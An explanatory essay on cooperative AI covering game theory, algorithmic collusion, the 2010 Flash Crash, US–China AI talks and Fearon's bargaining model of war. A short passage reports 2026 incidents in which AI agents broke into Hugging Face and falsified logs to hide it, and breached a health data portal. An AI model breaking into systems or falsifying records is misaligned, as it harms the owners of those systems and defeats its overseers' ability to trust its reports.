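# Cooperative AI: why powerful AI systems with conflicting aims need to learn to avoid pointless conflict

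## What is cooperative AI, and what makes a conflict pointless?

Cooperative AI is a field that studies how AI systems, and the people and organisations they act for, can find and keep to arrangements that leave them all better off. It took shape under that name around 2020 and draws on machine learning, game theory, economics and political science. It mainly studies failures like those in lawsuits and arms races, where each side pursues its own interest competently and every side ends up with less than it could have had.

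Suppose a supplier delivers a shipment late and the customer refuses to pay the $10,000 invoice in full. Each firm has an AI system negotiate for it. The supplier tells its system to recover as much as possible, and the customer tells its system to pay as little as possible. Each system rejects every offer from the other, and the case goes to an arbitrator, who orders the customer to pay half the invoice. The proceedings cost each firm $3,000 in fees and staff time, so the supplier ends up with $2,000 and the customer spends $8,000. A settlement at $5,000 would have left each firm $3,000 better off, and any price between $2,000 and $8,000 would have been better for both than arbitration.

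Each of the two systems is an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of actions, and the firm it acts for is its *principal*. Both agents had *intent alignment*, meaning that each tried to do what its principal wanted, but the money was still wasted. The two firms were in a *mixed-motive setting*, where the parties' interests partly coincide and partly clash. They disagreed over the price, but both would have liked to avoid the $6,000 in costs.

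Economists describe this waste using the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no party can do better unless another does worse. Every settlement price lies on the frontier, since a move from $5,000 to $6,000 gives the supplier exactly what it takes from the customer. Arbitration lies off it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, uses *conflict* to mean any outcome off the frontier in a mixed-motive setting. Such a conflict is pointless in the sense that some party could have done better without another doing worse.

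This differs slightly from the everyday meaning, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. It includes war and litigation, but also cases where people exhaust a shared fishery without any ill will toward each other. A settlement at $9,500 might be grossly unfair to the customer and still not be a conflict, because the supplier gains whatever the customer loses. The definition sets no minimum loss, so arbitration that cost each firm one dollar would also qualify, and how much a conflict matters depends on the size of the loss.

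### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how sensible choices produce such a loss. Hammond and colleagues give an everyday example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose at leisure and cancel the rest. This serves the user very well if only one assistant does it, but if they all do, nobody can find a table. In a version with just two users, A and B, "cooperate" means booking one table and "defect" means booking them all. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

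| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

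It is also the only one of the four outcomes off the Pareto frontier, because mutual cooperation would give both sides 3. The lopsided outcomes are on the frontier because any change would leave the side with 5 worse off. Taking turns at exploiting each other, or tossing a coin to decide who does, would give each side an average of 2.5, which is less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

All this assumes that the two sides meet once. Suppose instead that they meet indefinitely, and that each gives the next round a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. Each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium,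 so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The dilemma also has one obvious cooperative outcome, whereas the two firms in the invoice dispute could both have accepted any of a range of prices and had opposite preferences among them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with ways AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, criticizes the repeated dilemmas that machine-learning researchers had mostly studied for missing this kind of disagreement. It points out that in many real disputes, several outcomes could each count as cooperative, and the parties disagree about which to choose.

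### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from two other failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone outside the group wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to act together by agents that have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment was small, used an old model, and built in the incompatibility on purpose, so its failure rate doesn't predict how often such failures would happen on real roads. But it shows that a shared goal is not enough when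 agents have no chance to agree on a convention first. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not extend that expectation to conflict, where the parties have different aims.

*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that is unwanted because it harms someone outside the group. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, and Hammond and colleagues cite investigations that found margins up by 28% in markets with two competing stations. A price war is a prisoner's dilemma for the two sellers, and they avoid it by keeping prices high at motorists' expense. Whether an agreement counts as a success or as collusion therefore depends on how it affects people outside it, which can't be judged from the agents' own payoffs alone.

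### Why chess, Go and poker taught so little about this

For decades the best-known achievements of game-playing AI came from chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Every outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, so conflict in the sense used here cannot occur, and an AI cannot learn to avoid it by playing them.

Zero-sum games attracted researchers partly because they are unusually tractable. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. A developer can therefore build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. An equilibrium strategy no longer offers this guarantee when the players' interests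 overlap. Driving on the left is safe only where other drivers do the same, and no amount of practice there will reveal which side people drive on elsewhere.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers have given zero-sum games far more attention than their importance in the real world warrants. In two-player games with two options each, there are 144 distinct ways for the players to rank the outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player nearly always creates some opportunity to cooperate, even if only for two players to combine against the other. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, they found that 10–15% of machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. They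 acknowledge that the keywords were a rough proxy, and a count of abstract games does not measure how often each kind occurs in practice. They believe that pure conflict is rare in real life, but they did not measure this.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from the older work on poker, later improved the performance of algorithms in mixed-motive games. By 2020 researchers were also moving on to games such as Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. But a team with a single goal has no reason to bluff or break a promise, so these games leave out trust and commitment, just as chess does. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that, until recently, most multi-agent work had dealt with either pure cooperation or pure competition.

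### How the field began

Three research agendas, all from around 2020, set out to fill that gap, and their authors had quite different worries.

The first, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, by Jesse Clifton, looked for technical and political measures to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society as the industrial revolution did. The center's motive was to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and it considers agents that deliberately cause suffering, for instance by carrying out a threat, one of the most likely sources of such suffering. It grants that the case for this work is clearer for people who prioritize reducing suffering than for others who care about the long-term future, but it thinks both groups have reason to support the work.

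Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote about the risk of human extinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They classified research by the number of people giving instructions and the number of AI systems receiving them, from one person with one system up to many people with many systems. Technical work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on one person with one system. Critch and Krueger feared that a catastrophe could also come from many systems interacting, with no single one to blame. They pointed to the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which the trading algorithms of competing firms drove a sudden collapse in prices. They argued that it would be wise to work out solutions before anyone needed them, though they did not predict that people would fail to manage such systems.

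*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* followed in December 2020, written for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Most of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They started from the more everyday observation that cooperation is a problem at every scale, from merging traffic to preparing for pandemics, and used Covid-19 as an example of the stakes. AI, they wrote, could help people cooperate as well as take part in cooperation itself. *Cooperative AI*, a 2021 commentary in the journal *Nature* by Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield and colleagues, called on scientists to rethink AI as "deeply social".

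That commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field. Its initial $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's page *Cooperative AI Foundation*. In Idealist's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*, the foundation explains its purpose by saying that climate change, nuclear war and pandemics are problems of cooperation, and that AI will increasingly help solve them or make them worse.

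Someone could reject any one of these motives and still want the research. But the founders' agreement should not count as independent confirmation, because they are a small, connected group. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Dafoe and Clifton among its trustees, Clifton also works for the funder, and Hammond is the foundation's research director.

It is fair to ask whether the field was new. Computer scientists had studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s, and Sarit Kraus had made the case for studying mixed-motive problems in 1997. Dafoe and colleagues cite this history themselves. They answer that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive. They argue that people working on negotiation software, human–machine interaction and the causes of war were not talking to one another enough, though only the results can show whether the bet was right.

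### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the skills and arrangements that make cooperation possible under four headings.

*Understanding* means taking proper account of what others will do and why. In their example, two researchers must each choose a problem to work on. One strongly prefers the first problem, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the second researcher does not know about that preference, he may pick the wrong problem, and both lose a collaboration that neither had reason to refuse.

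Sometimes both sides know each other's preferences perfectly and still need *communication*. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together do best, but a hunter who tries it alone does worst, so each may settle for a hare out of caution. One hunter can solve this by saying "stag". The other can believe him, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by hunting the stag as he said. Talk helps much less when interests clash. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that he will not swerve, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

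A *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out, can succeed where talk fails. In the restaurant bookings example, A's assistant might bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, B's does. B's assistant can then no longer get 5. It gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The same ability would make threats believable, which is one reason the field's founders worry about misuse.

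*Institutions* are the formal or informal rules that shape what everyone does, and they can change the game itself. If the town fined every defector 3 points, defecting against a cooperator would bring 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector would bring −2 instead of 1. Cooperation would then be the better choice in both cases, so nobody would defect and nobody would pay the fine. Congestion charges for city traffic, one of Dafoe and colleagues' examples, work the same way.

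### Skill at cooperating is not kindness

All four headings concern what agents can do, with their goals held fixed. A *cooperative capability* is a skill that helps an agent reach mutual gains whatever it wants. A *cooperative disposition* is a tendency in what the agent wants or does that favours such gains, such as patience or the absence of spite. The field works mainly on capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' basic preferences as given and leave it to alignment researchers to make an AI system want what its principal wants.

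The invoice dispute suggests why. If the supplier's agent had been generous, it might have settled for $2,500 and avoided arbitration, but the supplier would then have had good reason to replace it with a harder bargainer. An agent that can find the $5,000 settlement and get both sides to keep to it serves its principal better than one that gives money away, so firms will go on using it. Another obstacle is practical. Independent companies build these agents for their own purposes, and Hammond and colleagues doubt that a remedy will help much if it requires someone to rewrite every agent's goals.

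They do not dismiss dispositions, though. In simple simulated environments, agents have cooperated more when researchers gave them an aversion to unequal outcomes or made them care more about future rewards, which amounts to raising *d* in the repeated dilemma. The Center on Long-Term Risk goes further, arguing that an agent with a strong wish to find efficient agreements might work out good bargaining methods unaided, while an agent without that wish may never use the methods researchers provide.

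Spite can rule out a deal however skilled the negotiators are. Suppose the supplier's agent valued every dollar the customer lost as highly as a dollar gained for the supplier. It would then refuse any offer below $5,000, because arbitration would cost the customer more than it cost the supplier. The range of acceptable deals would shrink from $2,000–$8,000 to $5,000–$8,000. If the customer's agent were equally spiteful, both sides would accept only a price of exactly $5,000. With any more spite on both sides, no price would be acceptable to both.

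## Will there be several powerful AI systems with different aims?

The case for cooperative AI assumes a *multipolar* world, in which several actors or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. If one government or AI system controlled everything that mattered, disputes between agents might still waste money but could hardly lead to war, because the agents would all answer to the same authority, as two departments answer to the head of a firm.

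Powerful AI systems could have different aims because they serve different firms and people, serve rival governments, or pursue goals that nobody gave them. All three could happen at once, but some could lead to far more destruction than others.

### Agents of many firms and people

Businesses already use AI agents that deal with other businesses' agents. These agents have conflicting aims over prices, scarce capacity and who pays when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of advanced agents trade assets worth millions of dollars, though they described such groups as rare in 2025. They expect agents to spread to energy management and transport networks, where a failure could cut off power or stop trains as well as lose money.

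*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes how control weakens as agents interact with agents run by others. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several companies share a platform under agreed rules, none can directly change or stop another's agents. On the open internet, agents may encounter unfamiliar agents with no common authority over them.

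Suppose thousands of factories use AI agents to buy their electricity. On a hot afternoon, each agent expects the price to jump at six o'clock, so it charges its factory's batteries at five. As with the restaurant bookings, this works only if few agents do it. If they all do, the surge overloads the grid and every factory loses power. Inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is doing its job.

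In their framework, Reid and colleagues describe ways such systems could fail and who could prevent those failures. They do not measure how often the failures happen, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Financial markets are a real example, because competing firms automated their trading long before language models existed.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the two federal regulators that investigated, the program tried to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

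High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

This passing back and forth raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 900. If the traders' programs then doubled the volume by swapping the same contracts, the target would rise to 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once needed more than five hours to sell this many contracts.

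The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and the panic spread to individual shares. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and most prices had recovered by about three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most absurd prices.

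People still argue about the cause. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with large orders he intended to cancel, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. On either account, programs working for competing firms reacted to one another faster than anyone could work out what was happening. Much of what sellers lost went to buyers, so the waste was smaller than the price falls suggest. The programs were also far simpler than today's agents, which might notice that a price of one penny makes no sense, so the crash is better evidence about speed and feedback than about how modern agents would trade.

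### AI systems run by rival governments

The United States and China are the main parties, though other states could join them. They compete over territory, alliances and technology, and their AI systems could damage power grids, satellites and communications. If a clash between them led to nuclear war, it could kill hundreds of millions of people.

A government that would prefer to keep people in charge of its weapons might still hand decisions to machines because people can be too slow. If an incoming missile will land in one minute and a crew needs two minutes to approve a response, the approval will come too late. The government might also fear falling behind a rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their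 adversaries. Any country that faces such a rival has a reason to speed up too.

Delegation can also happen without anyone ordering it. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a strike and no way to check the analysis behind it has only formal control over the decision.

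The American defence analyst Paul Scharre and others have written about the *flash war*, a hypothetical military version of the Flash Crash. In one possible scenario, one country's system detects enemy drones drifting closer and switches on its targeting radar. The other country's system treats the radar as preparation for an attack and moves its missile launchers. The first system detects the movement and jams the launchers' communications, and the second fires before it loses contact. Each step might be a reasonable defensive precaution, and the whole exchange could be over before commanders had time to intervene.

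No such war has happened, and Liao says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war or make one worse. AI could even give leaders more time, for instance by spotting a threat earlier or sorting through intelligence faster. The comparison with markets is worrying because an exchange stopped trading during the Flash Crash and then cancelled the worst trades, whereas two armies have no intermediary that can halt the fighting or undo a missile strike.

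Slowness has been useful in past crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missile sites. Kennedy had days to consider other options and chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. If machines had responded to the first photographs of the sites within seconds, neither leader would have had that time.

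How hard it is to avoid this depends on what each government would do if it could trust the other. If each would keep people in control as long as its rival did the same, they are in something like a Stag Hunt, and reassurance could be enough. If each would automate anyway to gain an advantage, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and promises will achieve little unless each can check what the other is doing.

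### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have started to talk about some of this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover American limits on chip exports, one of the most bitter disputes between the two countries. Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

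The channel is for cases where one side might mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately.

A hotline can help with this only once governments have decided when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Depending on that threshold, a stolen model, a break-in by an agent or a market crash might or might not qualify.

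Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. On 20 November Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of them and no start date for negotiations. The same day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

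This understanding goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the summit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not yet settled what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer with twenty seconds to approve a strike counts as human involvement.

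The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue gets under way") reports that the two sides confirmed a further round of talks for 27 November. It counts the September talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, as the first round. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposes that they go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

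The dialogue has so far produced a plan for a hotline and a spoken understanding about military decisions, but the rivalry has continued. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the summit began. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

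A small start may still be worthwhile. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, written after a 2018 workshop on great-power competition, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended that rivals begin with concrete, low-stakes problems, so that they would have precedents and working contacts when they faced harder ones. An incident channel fits that advice well. It requires neither side to give up a weapon or slow its research, which makes it easier to accept but also limits what it can prevent.

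### AI systems that pursue goals of their own

An AI system could also come to pursue something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. If several did, they might clash with people and with one another over computing power, electricity, money or influence. The possible damage ranges from a broken website to people losing all control of their future. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

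Cases at the milder end of this range occurred in 2026. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

These incidents show that agents can act together against the wishes of the company that runs them. They do not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, because an agent may break into a computer simply as a shortcut to finishing its task. The agents in the Hugging Face case also did not fight one another. Hammond and colleagues warn that a group of agents could also develop goals that nobody can trace to any single member, so the parties to a future conflict might be hard to identify in advance.

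Two misaligned systems may have the same aims, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways. But systems with the same aims can still clash. If two systems each aim to control as many computers as possible, for example, they have a strong reason to fight over them. Whether people should care how such systems treat one another is a separate moral and strategic question.

### How widely is power spread?

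Several countries and companies are currently developing advanced AI. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief matters as much as the actual size of the gap, because a country that still expects to win has little reason to accept second place.

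The gap in hardware may be wider. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, though he had an interest in saying so because he was defending the American restrictions. If he is right, China could match American models for a while and still struggle to run as many copies of its own.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone may download and run, spread power further. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they took about three months on average to match the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A lag of a few months would mean that many groups can soon obtain roughly what the leader has today. However, the estimate is a year old, and the gap may have changed since. Test scores also leave out much of what makes a government or company powerful, such as data centres,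 factories and armed forces.

### Could one system or coalition win outright?

A sceptic can accept all of this as a description of the present and still reject the multipolar premise. If AI systems become good enough to do AI research, better systems would speed up the development of still better ones, and a small lead could become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. If somebody gained one, conflict between AIs would be a temporary problem, and researchers might do better to work on making the winner safe.

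A small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival when its AI begins to do research at ten times the old pace. Over the next three months, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. Even if the rival then speeds up tenfold too, it will still be three months behind, and that gap will now represent 30 months of progress at the old pace instead of three.

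The tenfold figure is made up, and several things could keep the real one lower. Experiments take chips and time, however quickly an AI thinks of them. The rival could steal the leader's model or learn from its published results. A technical lead also may not give the leader power over others. A country that is 30 months behind in AI but has nuclear missiles hidden on submarines can still refuse to obey. The objection therefore holds only if the acceleration is large, the leader keeps its secrets, and the new technology overcomes older weapons. Nobody can rule this out, but it is a lot to assume.

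Even if one AI model came to dominate, that would not end all conflict between AIs, because copies of the model could be given opposite instructions. Software is cheap to copy, and Hammond and colleagues point out that the cost of training a leading system can be spread over millions of copies. In the invoice dispute of the previous section, the supplier and the customer could both have used the same model from the same company, and one copy would still have argued for $10,000 and the other for $0.

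A winning coalition would have a similar problem, because its members would have to divide what they had won. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together in 1945 and were rivals within a few years.

The sceptic can fairly reply that a dominant government could make its citizens' agents settle their disputes in court, just as states now stop most quarrels between firms from turning violent. The copies would still waste money, but they would probably not destroy cities. If a single winner is very likely, the case for cooperative AI as a way to prevent catastrophe is much weaker, and the remaining reason to pursue it is mostly to save money.

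Conflict could still break out before anyone has won. The more complete the winner's victory would be, the more each competitor stands to lose by coming second, and a government that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight while it still can. This period might be short, but a single war could be disastrous. Competitors in a hurry may also cut corners on safety, which Duettmann and colleagues considered a primary concern. The prospect of a single winner therefore makes cooperation more important before anyone wins, even though it would matter less afterwards.

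### Would spreading power make catastrophe more or less likely?

If a dominant power would end major wars, having fewer powerful actors may seem better. With *n* actors, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. One actor makes no pairs, two make one, five make 10, and ten make 45.

Long before AI, political scientists disagreed about whether many great powers are safer than two. In 1964 Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that a larger number of great powers makes war less likely, partly because each has less attention to give to a quarrel with any one of the others. Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that two powers are safer, since each knows whom to watch and is less likely to miscalculate. The Cold War ended without a direct war between the superpowers, which fits Waltz's view, but it is only one case, and the superpowers came very close to war at times.

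Deutsch and Singer's argument may also not apply well to AI. A foreign minister can follow only so many crises at once, but a government with enough chips can run another copy of its AI analyst for every rival. Limited attention would then no longer keep quarrels small.

The danger of many actors having advanced AI depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. If each actor could cause a catastrophe alone, and had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk with ten independent actors would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With fifty it would be about 39%. On these assumptions, giving more people access to the technology is extremely dangerous, even if nearly all of them are careful.

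If defence is easier than attack, hospitals, banks and small countries with good AI of their own could repair weaknesses before an attacker found them, and one reckless actor could do only limited harm. Several powers could also join forces against one that tried to conquer the rest. Taking AI away from the defenders in the name of safety would then make conquest easier.

The balance may differ between technologies. A company can repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a country may need months to produce a vaccine against a new pathogen. Someone could therefore reasonably want to share AI tools for cyber defence widely but restrict those that help to design biological viruses.

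One argument against a single dominant power is that no one could stop it if it made a serious mistake. In a multipolar world, if one AI system pursued a harmful goal, other governments and their AI systems might notice and be strong enough to stop it.

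## Why would capable agents fight when fighting costs them all?

Powerful AI systems with different aims will have disputes, but they need not fight over them. Fighting uses up some of what both sides want, so they could usually do better by agreeing on roughly the division that a fight would have produced and keeping what fighting would have used up. Wars between states pose the same puzzle, and the standard account of it is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

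Leaders may start a war because they are irrational and overlook the losses it will bring, or because soldiers and citizens will bear those losses for them. Even leaders who weigh everything correctly may end up fighting. Fearon studies this last case, partly because nobody can judge how much irrationality contributes to war without knowing what rational leaders would do. This case is a natural starting point for AI too, since a system without human anger and pride could still face the problems he describes.

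### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome. Fighting therefore leaves A with 60 − 10 = 50 on average, and B with 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. If A gets 60, for example, each side gains 10 compared with fighting.

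Fearon calls this set of deals the *bargaining range*. If A wins with probability *p*, and the costs as a share of the prize are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the total cost of fighting, here 20. A change in relative strength moves the range without changing its width. If A won with probability 0.9, it would expect 80 from a fight and B would expect nothing, so the range would run from 80 to 100. Any deal in that range would heavily favor A but still leave both sides at least as well off as fighting.

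Several familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One side may expect to gain from a war, but it should still prefer a settlement that brings a larger gain. Kenneth Waltz argued that wars happen because no authority above the states prevents them. Fearon replies that this explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to fight instead of settling. A proper explanation has to identify what keeps the two sides from reaching a settlement or sticking to it.

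The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it exactly. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize in any proportion.

### Secrets about strength

Suppose now that only A knows how strong it is. With probability 0.3 A is strong and would win a fight with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is weak and would win with probability 0.5. Fighting still costs each side 10, so a strong A expects 70 from a fight and a weak A expects 40. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or fights. (When A is indifferent, assume it accepts.)

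| B offers A | If A is weak (70%) | If A is strong (30%) | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | Deal, B keeps 30 | Deal, B keeps 30 | 30 |
| **40** | Deal, B keeps 60 | Fight, B gets 10 | 45 |

Offering A 70 always avoids a fight, but B does better on average by offering 40 and accepting a 30% risk of one. If they do fight, both end up worse off than they would have been under any split giving a strong A between 70 and 90. B still made no mistake, given what it knew. It would prefer to offer 70 only if it thought A was at least 60% likely to be strong.

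A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong. But if B offered 70 to anyone who claimed to be strong, a weak A would make the same claim and get 70 instead of 40. B therefore learns nothing from the claim and offers 40 as before. Fearon proves this for a more general version of the game. As long as making a claim does not itself change either side's payoff, and the side making the offer does not choose at random, that side makes the same offer whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change.

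He finds the same problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would say such things whether or not it meant to fight.

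Governments can make their claims more believable by accepting a burden or risk, such as mobilizing troops, signing an alliance or staking a leader's reputation at home. This works only if a bluffing government would be unwilling to do the same. A bluffing government is especially likely to avoid steps that create a real risk of war, so a government may make war more likely in order to show that it would fight.

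If a strong A could prove its strength, B could offer slightly more than 70 to an A that did so and 40 to an A that didn't, since only a weak A would stay silent. There would be no fights, and B would average almost 51 instead of 45. Better information therefore removes this cause of fighting, provided that A can reveal it safely.

An agent often can't prove its strength to a rival without losing the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region. Telling the Russians how it planned to exploit them might have won concessions, but it would also have ruined the plan. An AI agent that had found a flaw in a rival's software would be in the same position, because the rival could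 fix the flaw as soon as the agent demonstrated it.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study a way around this for computer agents that can inspect one another. Each agent reveals its secrets only if the other has credibly committed to a particular agreement. In the example, the rival would first commit to using what it learned only to settle the dispute.

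Secrets can also lead a side to fight even when it expects to lose. A small country may resist a large one so that others will think it hard to subdue. A company's negotiating agent might take a hopeless case to arbitration for the same reason, if it expects a thousand other customers to hear about the result.

### Promises that nobody can believe

Suppose now that both sides know everything, and the prize is worth 100 in each of three periods. A single fight settles who gets the prize in all remaining periods, and each side loses 10 once by fighting. B would win a fight in the first period with probability 0.5. But A is growing stronger, and from the second period on B would win with probability only 0.1.

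If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 300, for an expected 140 after costs of 10. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, A could fight for the remaining 200 and expect 180 − 10 = 170, so it will leave B no more than 30 from then on. Peace therefore gives B at most 130, and B attacks. A also expects 140 from the war, so together they waste 20 of the 300 they could have shared.

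An even split in every period would give each side 150, which both prefer to 140. But A would then receive 100 over the last two periods, when it could get 170 by fighting. Once A had grown strong, it would demand better terms, and B can foresee this. A may be sincere when it promises to keep to the even split, but it will still gain by breaking that promise later.

As Fearon stresses, a declining state like B fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. In his version of the model, the rising side dictates those terms. In the example, this would leave B only 10 in the later periods, giving it an even stronger reason to attack.

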